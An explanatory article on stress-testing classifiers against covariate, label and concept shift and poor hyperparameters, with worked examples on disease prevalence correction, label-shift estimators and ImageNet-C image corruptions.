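# Stress testing classifiers against data shift, label shift and poor hyperparameters before deployment

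## What a stress test is and which changes it can simulate

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by computing a score. An email filter, for example, sorts messages into junk and ordinary mail. Stress testing a classifier means evaluating it on data changed in a chosen way to see whether it still meets a stated requirement. Stress tests are needed because classifiers often do well on the data their developers set aside for testing but do badly in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the eye photographs because clinics had taken them in poor light.

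### What a held-out score covers

Developers normally split their labelled examples at random into training, validation and test data. They fit models to the training data, then compare candidate models and settings on the validation data and keep the best. Finally, they evaluate the chosen model on the test data, which they haven't used in either step, and report that score. This is an in-distribution test because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

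The score supports an expectation about more data of the same kind, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the contract covers only aggregate performance, a classifier can meet it and still fail badly on a small group of cases. It also doesn't cover data that has shifted away from the training distribution. Finally, the score can't distinguish between models that do equally well on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere, a condition the paper calls underspecification.

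### Which part of the data changes

Write X for the input and Y for its true class. The data follow a joint distribution P(X,Y), which splits in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The first split describes how often each kind of input turns up and how likely each class is given that input. The second describes how common each class is and what the inputs within it look like. The usual names for shifts depend on which of these factors has changed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still sorts shifts this way.

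A data shift is a change in P(X). When P(Y|X) stays the same, it is usually called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a lorry does not, and a person would usually still recognise one in a dark picture.

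A label shift changes how common each class is, P(Y), but not how inputs are distributed within each class, P(X|Y). For example, junk might fall from 50% to 5% of someone's mail while junk and ordinary messages each look the same as before.

A concept shift changes P(Y|X). Suppose an office that used to treat newsletters as ordinary mail decides to count them as junk. The same messages arrive in the same numbers, but the correct label for the newsletters has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes this as the hardest shift for any learned model, because nothing in the old training data could have revealed the new rule.

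The definitions overlap more than the names suggest. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message is junk:

P(junk|X) / P(ordinary|X) = [P(X|junk) / P(X|ordinary)] × [P(junk) / P(ordinary)]

If a message's wording is 20 times as common in junk as in ordinary mail, and half of all mail is junk, the odds that the message is junk are 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. If junk makes up only a twentieth of the mail, the odds fall to 20 to 19, or 51%. P(Y|X) has changed even though the definition of junk has not, so a filter that still outputs 95% is badly overconfident. However, if all positive cases fall in one range of values and all negative cases in a separate range, a change in class frequencies leaves P(Y|X) the same, and the change fits the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues remove this ambiguity by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which P(X|Y)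 also changes.

The table follows their conventions, with a last row for a change of instrument.

| Change | Overall inputs | Class frequencies | Inputs within each class | Class given the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | change | may change | change | stays |
| Label shift | change | change | stay | changes |
| Concept shift | stay | change | change | changes |
| New measuring device | change | stay | change | usually changes |

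The last row matters a good deal in medicine. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently, assume covariate shift, and apply the standard correction, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This hardly helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors. The same patient produces different readings there, so a given reading no longer means what it did at the first hospital. The hospital needed to calibrate its monitors. Covariate shift and a change in measurement can both change P(X), so telling them apart requires knowing how the data were produced.

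Most real changes mix several types of shift. Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts "more common than not" in healthcare. One of their examples is lung cancer screening that expands to more ages and to people who have never smoked. This changes the ages and smoking histories in the inputs. Doctors also find some cancers earlier, before much weight loss, so P(X|Y) changes. Cancer is presumably rarer among the people now screened, which would change P(Y). Outside medicine, González and colleagues point to 2017, when Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet. A model tracking opinion about a politician would have received longer texts while opinions were also changing. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) records the complaint that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that includes both. Testers still simulate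 pure shifts because they know what caused a drop in score under one. A sensible plan is to test the pure shifts separately and then at least one realistic combination.

### Hyperparameters and random seeds

A classifier can also fail because of how its developers trained it. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, rather than values the algorithm learns from the data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Regularisation strength controls how heavily training penalises complicated solutions. A strength that suits a few hundred noisy examples may keep the model too simple when it trains on a hundred thousand.

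Finding good hyperparameter values takes a lot of computing time. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) write the problem as the search for the best value of f(λ) = M(A(λ)), where λ is the list of settings, A the training algorithm and M the measure of performance. Each evaluation of f requires training a whole model. In their example, ResNet-50, a common image network, takes more than two hours to train on a standard set of small pictures on one rented cloud machine, so testing every combination of ten learning rates and five regularisation strengths would take over 100 hours. Franceschi and colleagues say that in practice people look for "reasonably good" settings rather than the best ones.

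A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers can search for a better learning rate and hope that it will serve them again next time. A seed that happened to do well carries no such hope, and its luck can pass for the merit of a setting. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a comparison of training algorithms, dealt with this by tuning on one seed and then repeating the best setting with ten. (Its smallest tuning budget was a single run, which is not far from what a hurried team can afford.)

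Poor hyperparameters are a fault that a team can foresee. According to Klein, Seeger and Archambeau (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, practitioners often set them by trial and error or leave them at their default values. Retraining also easily carries old settings over to new data, especially when it is routine. *When to Retrain* (2026) describes production teams that retrain every night, when an alarm fires, or when somebody notices a problem. Celik and Vanschoren (2020), in *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data*, explain that keeping the original configuration assumes it will remain useful and only the fitted model is out of date. This avoids a new search, but they warn that it may work less well when the data have changed a lot.

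A team can simulate the effect of keeping old hyperparameters after the data shifts. Before release, it retrains the classifier on shifted data with the old hyperparameters and again with newly tuned ones, using several random seeds for each, and compares the scores on the same test data. The difference measures how much the old hyperparameters lower the score. This tests the training procedure, whereas most stress tests examine one finished classifier.

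### Three forms of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stratified evaluations (scores by subgroup), shifted evaluations (scores on a shifted data set) and contrastive evaluations (paired comparisons of an input with its altered copy).

A tester can score a classifier by subgroup without new data by dividing the ordinary test set by a feature, such as skin type or hospital, and computing the score for each part. These scores can also be used to forecast the effect of sub-population shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines as a change in the proportions of groups, with each group staying as it was. Under that assumption, the new overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the new proportions. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy on day pictures and 70% on night pictures scores 92.5% on a test set with 10%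 night pictures, and will score 82.5% once half the pictures are taken at night. This calculation does not work for groups missing from the test set, or for measures such as AUC (the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one), which is not an average over single cases.

To test a classifier on shifted data, the tester builds or collects a test set from a new distribution and compares the average score on it with the in-distribution score. The tester can transform existing inputs and keep their labels, for example by adding noise to every picture, or gather new data in a different way, for example with a different instrument. Transforming inputs takes little effort and gives exact control over the change, but gathering new data also captures side effects that nobody thought to program.

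A paired comparison tests a classifier on individual cases. The tester alters an input in a way that should not change its class, then checks whether the prediction changes. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a skin-cancer model can learn to react to the ink. Butler and colleagues describe image-editing methods that remove the marks, so that a tester can see whether the prediction depended on them. Average accuracy can hide such behaviour. If an alteration makes ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays the same even though the predictions for twenty patients have changed.

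The two methods that alter inputs both assume that the true label still applies afterwards, which can be false. If an X-ray is blurred enough, for example, nobody can see the fracture. A wrong answer at that severity reflects lost information that no other classifier would have recovered.

### The steps of a test

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness with four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to consider, and a tolerance. The target T is robust if, for every value m in the domain, setting the modifier to m moves T by no more than the tolerance α. A procedure based on this definition has six steps.

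1. State the requirement, with a number and a population. "The filter catches at least 90% of junk in office mail" is open to refutation; "the filter is reliable" isn't.

2. Choose the change, and say which factor of the joint distribution it is meant to move.

3. Choose the severities. Severity is the size of a simulated shift, and its unit depends on the change: a drop in brightness, a difference in the share of positives, or, as in Celik and Vanschoren's account of drift, a distance between the old and the new distribution. Several levels are better than one, because performance may hold steady for a while and then collapse. Researchers who study methods for estimating class frequencies often run the share of positives across the whole range from 0 to 100%. González and colleagues report criticism of this practice, on the grounds that many of the resulting shifts are implausible. The alternative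 is dated records in which frequencies drift naturally, but such data are rare and sometimes contain little drift. A tester can use both: severities from past records to decide whether the classifier passes, and more extreme ones to find out where it breaks.

4. Hold all else fixed, including the classifier's weights and its decision threshold. To produce a label shift, González and colleagues remove examples of one class at random, so that those left still look like their class. Removing the shortest messages would have changed P(X|Y) too. For a shift in the inputs they vary the proportion of book reviews to electronics reviews in steps of a tenth, and set the share of positive reviews separately.

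5. Measure the drop with its uncertainty. At 90% accuracy on 500 cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.6 percentage points either way, and for the difference between two separate samples of that size it is about 3.7. A two-point drop would then mean little. Using the same 500 cases before and after the change helps a great deal. If 15 answers go from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the drop is again two points, but the interval shrinks to about 1.7 points either way, and the drop is probably real. When the question concerns the training procedure, the tester must also repeat the training. González and colleagues draw 50 test samples at each severity and run the whole experiment with ten different training samples.

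6. Compare the drop with a limit set beforehand. How much loss is tolerable depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote allow a model that supports clinical decisions much less than one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The date of the decision matters because almost any result looks acceptable to a team with a release scheduled for Monday.

Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish testing a classifier from improving it. If a classifier fails a test with darkened pictures, the team can legitimately add darkened pictures to the training data, and the next score will very likely rise. But the darkening test is then weaker evidence of how the classifier will handle fog or a dirty lens, so the team needs to test the repaired classifier on an alteration it hasn't trained on.

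### Which changes a team can foresee

Some changes are both foreseeable and easy to simulate. Class frequencies vary by season and place, cameras record in poor light, hospitals replace scanners, and teams retrain models with old settings. In these cases testers have the data or a reasonable model of the change, and only need to settle how severe the simulated change should be.

Other changes are foreseeable but hard to simulate. Anyone who builds a sepsis model can expect doctors to revise the definition of sepsis, as they did when they moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, but nobody can relabel the test set until the new criteria exist. A tester can simulate a simpler revision, such as a moved cut-off on a measured quantity. González and colleagues use reviews rated from one to five stars, so a tester can change which ratings count as positive without changing the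 texts. Butler and colleagues add changes in workflow, professional norms and how institutions allocate resources, and say that these may be impossible to describe mathematically. Performative shift, in which using the classifier changes the data, is also hard to simulate because it depends on how people will respond.

A stress test can't simulate a change that nobody anticipated. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international classification until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A tester in 2018 might have simulated a rise in pneumonia, but probably not a new disease recorded as pneumonia. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing methods list failure modes and sources of shift at design time, and proposes testing shifts as they appear in production. Monitoring a classifier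 in production is also difficult. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that to detect a label shift directly, a hospital needs true labels from before and after the change, and these are scarce.

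## A disease classifier when the disease becomes rarer

Suppose a hospital tests a disease classifier on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. The classifier's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 ill patients. Its specificity is 95%, so it wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones. This gives a precision of 66.7% and an accuracy of 94.5%.

A few years later, only 1% of the patients are ill. Nothing else about the ill or the healthy patients has changed, so this is a pure label shift. The classifier now raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Precision has fallen to 15.4%, while accuracy has risen slightly to 94.95%.

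| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 48.6% | 94.75% | 95% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 26.9% | 94.9% | 98% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 94.95% | 99% |

At any prevalence, accuracy stays between the sensitivity (90%) and the specificity (95%). It rises here because healthy patients, whom the classifier labels correctly more often, make up more of the total. The last column shows why this rise means little. When prevalence falls below about 5.3%, a rule that flags nobody is more accurate than the classifier, and the classifier's false alarms outnumber its true ones.

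Precision falls for the same reason the probability of junk fell in the email example. An alarm multiplies the odds that a patient is ill by 18, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity, here 5%). Label shift doesn't change that factor, but the odds before the alarm fall from 1/9 to 1/99. To keep its old precision at 1% prevalence, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.45%, roughly a tenth of its current rate.

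A team that required "accuracy of at least 94%" would pass the classifier in every row of the table. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change, since none of them depends on how many patients each class contains. Only a requirement on precision, or on false alarms per true alarm, reveals the change. How much the change matters depends on what follows an alarm. Total alarms have dropped from 1,350 to 585, so a clinic that follows each one with a cheap blood test has less work than before. But a clinic that follows each one with a biopsy now does eleven needless biopsies for every two useful ones, where it used to do one.

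### Simulating the change with labelled patients

With two classes and a fixed threshold, a tester can fill in the table above with simple arithmetic. Resampling a labelled test set is useful when there are many classes, or when the team wants to see how much results vary between samples or test a method that adapts the classifier. To lower the prevalence among the 10,000 patients to 1%, the tester keeps the 9,000 healthy ones and draws 91 of the 1,000 ill ones at random. With so few ill patients, the sensitivity measured in a single draw can easily be six percentage points above or below 90%, so the tester repeats the draw many times.

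Testers can simulate label shift in several ways when there are more than two classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) used three in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In one, called "tweak-one" shift, the tester sets one class's share of the data and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they varied that share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and repeated this for each class.

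In "knock-out" shift, the tester removes a chosen fraction of one class. Lipton and colleagues removed it from the training and validation data and left the test data whole, which simulates building a classifier while a disease is rare and using it once the disease has become common. To simulate a disease becoming rarer, the tester has to remove cases from the test set instead. González and colleagues note that the earliest protocol for two classes, from 2005, varied the prevalence in both the training and test data. This covers a common situation in medicine, where developers include extra ill patients in the training set so that the classifier has enough to learn from.

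Real datasets often have a few common classes and many rare ones. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, imitate this by giving class i, counting from zero, a size of N × ρ^(i/K), rounded down, where K is the number of classes and ρ sets how steeply the sizes fall. With five lung diseases, N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the sizes are 1,000, 630, 398, 251 and 158. The tester then shuffles the sizes among the classes, so a disease that was common in training may be the rarest in the test.

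The fourth recipe, Dirichlet shift, draws all the class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. When all classes have the same parameter α, the probability density of the shares π₁, …, π_K is proportional to the product of the terms π_i^(α−1). At α = 1 the product is constant, and every possible mix of shares is equally likely. Smaller values favour mixes in which a few classes take nearly everything, and larger values favour nearly equal shares. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, print actual draws for ten classes, three of which appear here as percentages:

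| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 44.3 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 46.4 | 18.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 13.0 |

At α = 0.1, four classes make up nearly 99% of the cases and three have almost none. At α = 10, every class has between 6% and 13% of the cases.

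A small α means a large shift only if the training classes were about equally common. For the disease classifier, equal parameters of 10 would produce prevalences mostly between 30% and 70%, which would not test the fall from 10% to 1% that worries a hospital. Unequal parameters solve this problem. For example, 2 for the ill and 98 for the healthy give prevalences that average 2%.

The tester also has to decide whether a case may appear more than once in the test set. Lipton and colleagues drew cases with replacement, which allows a test set of any size. Zhang and colleagues drew without replacement because, under an extreme shift, replacement can fill the test set with copies of the same few cases. Without replacement, however, the size of the test set changes from draw to draw.

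### Correcting a score for the new prevalence

Many classifiers output a probability for each patient, and a hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct it without retraining. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. Label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, so writing it out with the old and the new probabilities gives the same value:

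P_old(Y|X) P_old(X) / P_old(Y) = P_new(Y|X) P_new(X) / P_new(Y)

Solving for the new probability of a class gives

P_new(Y|X) = P_old(Y|X) × [P_new(Y) / P_old(Y)] × [P_old(X) / P_new(X)]

The last factor is hard to estimate, but the hospital doesn't need it because it is the same for every class. The hospital can multiply each class's old score by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then divide each product by the sum of the products. The division cancels the factor and makes the new scores add up to 1.

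Suppose a patient has a score of 0.6 at 10% prevalence, and prevalence then falls to 1%. The share of ill people changes by a factor of 0.1, and the share of healthy people by a factor of 1.1 (from 90% to 99%). Multiplying the patient's probabilities of being ill and healthy by these factors gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44. The corrected score is the first product divided by their sum, 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.12, so a patient with the same X-ray is now probably healthy.

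The old share in this formula is the share of ill patients in the data the classifier learned its probabilities from. If the developers trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients and never adjusted the scores, the old share is 50%, whatever the hospital's prevalence was. The same score of 0.6 then becomes about 0.015.

The correction also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of patients with a score of 0.6 really are ill. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Sipka and colleagues point out. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. This can leave the probabilities for some classes systematically too high or too low, so a later version adds a separate constant for each class.

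With two classes, the correction keeps the patients in the same order and changes only which of them pass a given threshold. A corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of about 0.92, so a hospital that keeps its threshold at 0.5 will raise far fewer false alarms but miss ill patients it used to catch. Zhang and colleagues found this trade-off with ten classes at α = 0.1. Correcting the scores raised accuracy slightly but lowered average recall (sensitivity averaged over the classes) by what they call a significant margin. They conclude that current ways of adapting a classifier to new class shares don't reliably improve it.

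The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag everyone whose probability of illness is above 0.1, so the patient at 0.12 still gets a follow-up. The correction supplies the right probability to compare with that threshold. A hospital that left the threshold at 0.5 out of habit would benefit little from the correction.

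The new prevalence may be available from another source. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) describes a country that has records of how common each subtype of a disease is but never measured the diagnostic markers the classifier needs, so it can't train its own model but can correct a foreign one. Heiser and colleagues also tested a related method, which adjusts all the predictions until their average matches the known class shares. It usually reduced the loss even when those shares were only approximate, though the benefit depended on the size of the shift and the quality of the shares. Small errors in the assumed prevalence matter when the disease is rare. If the hospital believes that 2% of its patients are ill when only 1% are, the corrected score is 0.22 instead of 0.12.

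### Estimating the prevalence from the alarms

Often nobody has recorded the new prevalence. The hospital can still count alarms, which come partly from ill patients and partly from healthy ones:

flagged share = true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The true positive rate is another name for sensitivity. Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

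In the example, the classifier flags 585 of 10,000 patients, or 5.85%, so the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%. The flagged share itself is almost six times the true prevalence. With this classifier, the flagged share overstates the prevalence when the prevalence is below a third and understates it above that. It also understates the change in prevalence, falling only from 13.5% to 5.85% while the disease became ten times rarer.

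Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, traces the formula to Gart and Buck. Lipton and colleagues say they learned of its roots in 1960s epidemiology only after submitting their paper. Tasche also explains why the formula needs only the classifier's yes or no for each patient. If ill patients look the same as before, the classifier flags the same proportion of them, and likewise for healthy patients. More generally, if the inputs satisfy label shift, so does any summary of them.

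The covariate shift assumption can fail after this simplification. Suppose some flagged patients have a 55% chance of illness and others have a 95% chance, and the hospital begins to see many more of the first kind. Each patient's probability is unchanged, but a smaller share of flagged patients are ill. A hospital that kept using its old precision would overestimate the prevalence.

Even if the label shift is exact, the prevalence estimate is imprecise when the disease is rare. If the hospital measured the false positive rate on 9,000 healthy patients and counts alarms among 10,000 new patients, the 95% interval around an estimate of 1% runs from about 0.25% to 1.75%. With only 1,000 healthy patients, the margin of error would be larger than the estimate. The flagged share can also fall below the 5% false positive rate by chance, in which case the formula gives a negative prevalence.

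### Many classes and unstable estimates

With more than two classes, every class can contribute wrong predictions to every other. Lipton and colleagues collect these rates in a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier predicts class i for a case that really belongs to class j. The share of predictions for class i in the new data is then

Q(predicted i) = Σ_j C_ij × Q(true j)

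or, for all classes at once, q = Cπ, where q lists the shares of the predictions and π the unknown class shares. The team estimates C on labelled validation data and q by counting predictions on the new data. It then computes π = C⁻¹q. Lipton and colleagues mostly use a variant in which the entries of C are joint probabilities, and the solution is the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. For the disease these ratios are 0.1 and 1.1, exactly the factors that correct a score.

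They state that the method works only if P(X|Y) stays fixed, every class in the new data occurs in the training data, and the matrix is invertible. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated.

The matrix for the disease has the rows (0.90, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.95), and its determinant is 0.85. The prevalence formula divides by this determinant, so a small determinant magnifies errors. If the classifier flagged 55% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones, the determinant would be 0.05, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimated prevalence by 20 points. The same thing happens with many classes when the classifier can hardly tell two of them apart. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of their ratios that grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the joint matrix and measures how close the matrix is to being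 uninvertible. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is no larger than the share of the rarest class in the training distribution, so a disease that makes up 1% of that distribution instead of 10% raises 1/σ² a hundredfold.

Sampling error can also push the estimated class shares below 0 or above 1. Sipka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and happens to assign every new case to the first. The formula then estimates the class shares as 4/3 and −1/3. A simple remedy is to cut off such values at 0 and 1, but Sipka and colleagues instead search among valid shares for those that make the observed predictions most likely, which needs no matrix inversion.

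Lipton and colleagues also suggest averaging predicted probabilities instead of counting predictions, merging classes that the classifier confuses, or leaving the classifier alone when σ is below a set limit. They recommend training on equal shares of each class if the team can choose the shares, and correcting the classifier only after a statistical test detects a shift.

### How the estimators compare

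The main alternative to the confusion matrix is expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from the old class shares, corrects every score for the current shares, averages the corrected scores to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. Suppose the disease classifier gives a flagged patient a probability of 66.7% and an unflagged one 1.2%, which are the correct values at the old prevalence. The estimated prevalence then falls from 10% to 5.0%, 3.4% and 2.6%, and eventually reaches 1%.

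Zhang and colleagues compared EM with simple counting of predictions, a version of the confusion-matrix method regularised to restrain extreme estimates, and a method of their own. Their method starts with the cases on which the classifier is most confident, then works through the rest, updating the class shares one case at a time. For CIFAR-10, they trained an image network on 20,000 pictures, set aside 10,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing, and drew 50 Dirichlet test sets for each value of α. They measured the mean squared error of the estimated ratios of new to old class shares. The table gives these errors, in thousandths, with 2,500 validation pictures. "Calibrated" means vector scaling, which gives every class its own scale and constant.

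| Estimator | α = 0.1, raw scores | α = 0.1, calibrated | α = 10, raw scores | α = 10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 50.1 | – | 1.30 | – |
| Regularised confusion matrix | 5.27 | 4.07 | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| EM | 14.06 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.03 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 12.62 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.35 |

Under the large shift, calibration mattered more than the choice between EM and the new method. It cut EM's error by a factor of almost 16, while the gap between the two methods stayed small. On raw scores, the confusion matrix was clearly better than either. Temperature scaling alone wasn't enough and left EM's error at 9.53. Under the small shift, plain counting beat both established methods on raw scores, presumably because there was little to correct and the corrections added noise.

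CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in each class, unlike a hospital's data on a rare disease. Hu and Barria trained networks on long-tailed data and averaged the results over 100 trials. They scored the estimates by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the estimated class shares are exactly right and grows as they move away from the true shares. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and a moderate tail (ρ = 0.2), the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues scored between 0.036 and 0.069 on shuffled test sets, slightly better than EM at 0.037 to 0.109. With a much steeper tail (ρ = 0.02), the confusion-matrix method became erratic and scored between 0.65 and 2.26, against 0.23 to 0.34 for EM. The method is likely to be similarly unstable when some classes are very rare in training.

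On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the order reversed. The confusion matrix method had a divergence of 0.30 to 0.35, and EM had one of about 1.5. Hu and Barria's method had the lowest divergence throughout, but new methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. A hospital can't choose an estimator from a ranking made on other data, but it can resample its own labelled patients to known prevalences and see which estimator recovers them.

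### When the remaining cases are milder

All these experiments resample cases at random within each class, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed, but a real disease may change as it becomes rarer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of ill patients used to have severe disease and 20% mild disease, and that the classifier flags 98% of severe cases and 58% of mild ones, which gives the original sensitivity of 90%. Then a vaccine brings the prevalence down to 1%, and because it prevents severe disease best, 80% of the remaining cases are mild. Sensitivity drops to 66%, so the classifier misses 34 of the 100 ill patients, compared with 10 under pure label shift. Precision falls to 11.8%, but accuracy is still 94.7%.

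The prevalence estimate is now too low, with no warning that it is wrong. The classifier flags 5.61% of patients, and the formula, which still assumes a sensitivity of 90%, returns 0.72% instead of the true 1%. If the false positive rate hasn't changed, the estimate equals the true prevalence multiplied by (new sensitivity − false positive rate) / (old sensitivity − false positive rate), here 0.61/0.85. The hospital would overestimate how well the vaccine had worked.

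Corrected scores have larger errors. Suppose mild disease shows as a faint shadow on the X-ray and severe disease as a dense one. Faint shadows are now four times as common among ill patients as before, which quadruples the odds of illness for a patient who has one. If that patient's original score was 0.6, the correction for prevalence gives 0.12, but the true probability is about 0.35. For a patient with a dense shadow and the same original score, the true probability is only about 0.03. The correction understates the risk for mild cases, which the classifier already misses most often.

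A change among the healthy patients would distort the prevalence estimate even more, because they make up 9,900 of the 10,000 patients. If a harmless infection that looks similar on an X-ray raises the false positive rate from 5% to 6%, and sensitivity stays at 90%, the estimated prevalence rises from 1% to about 2.2%. Testing only for changes in the disease would miss this error.

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved variable that affects both the inputs and the class, as vaccination does here, breaks both the label shift and covariate shift assumptions. They suggest weighting the old labelled data by the estimated class shares, then checking whether its inputs resemble the new ones. The yes-or-no alarms alone aren't enough for this check, because the estimate has already used the only number they provide. The X-rays could be used instead, but in this example the discrepancy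 is several dozen faint and dense shadows among 10,000 pictures, which a test could easily miss. In a broader comparison, González and colleagues found that many estimators that work under label shift weren't robust to other shifts, and none worked under every shift they simulated.

If the hospital has recorded severity, the tester can simulate this case too, by keeping the 9,000 healthy patients from the original test set and drawing 18 severe and 73 mild cases instead of 91 ill patients at random. This still assumes that mild cases look as they did before, but that is a weaker assumption than that ill patients as a whole do. If nobody recorded severity, doctors would have to grade the 1,000 ill patients first.

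## X-ray and mammogram classifiers tested on simulated scanners

When a hospital replaces an X-ray machine, its images change even though its patients are the same. Brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise all depend on the detector and on the software that processes its signal, so a classifier trained on the old machine's images may do worse on the new one's. Resampling or reweighting the old images can't simulate this, because none of them came from the new machine, so the tester has to alter the images themselves. The easiest way is to apply a filter, for example one that blurs or brightens every image. A newer way is to train a generative model that redraws each image as another scanner might have taken it.

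### Simple perturbations and ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, the model for many later tests with simple filters. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and damaged them in 15 ways, which they call corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
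- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of these corruptions imitate damage that has a physical cause. Shot noise, for instance, comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 damaged versions of the test set.

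Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, an older image network. If E(s,c) is the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A classifier can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures, so a second score, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on undamaged pictures first. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on undamaged pictures to an average of 80% on foggy ones, and a newer network's rises from 23.9% to 62%. (The figures for fog are invented.) The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 77.5%, but its relative corruption error is 104%, because its error rose by 38.1 percentage points and AlexNet's by only 36.5.

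The real results look much like this:

| Network | Error on undamaged pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because it makes fewer mistakes on all images. DenseNet-121 does slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones, so a team choosing between them by the standard test score would pick the less robust network.

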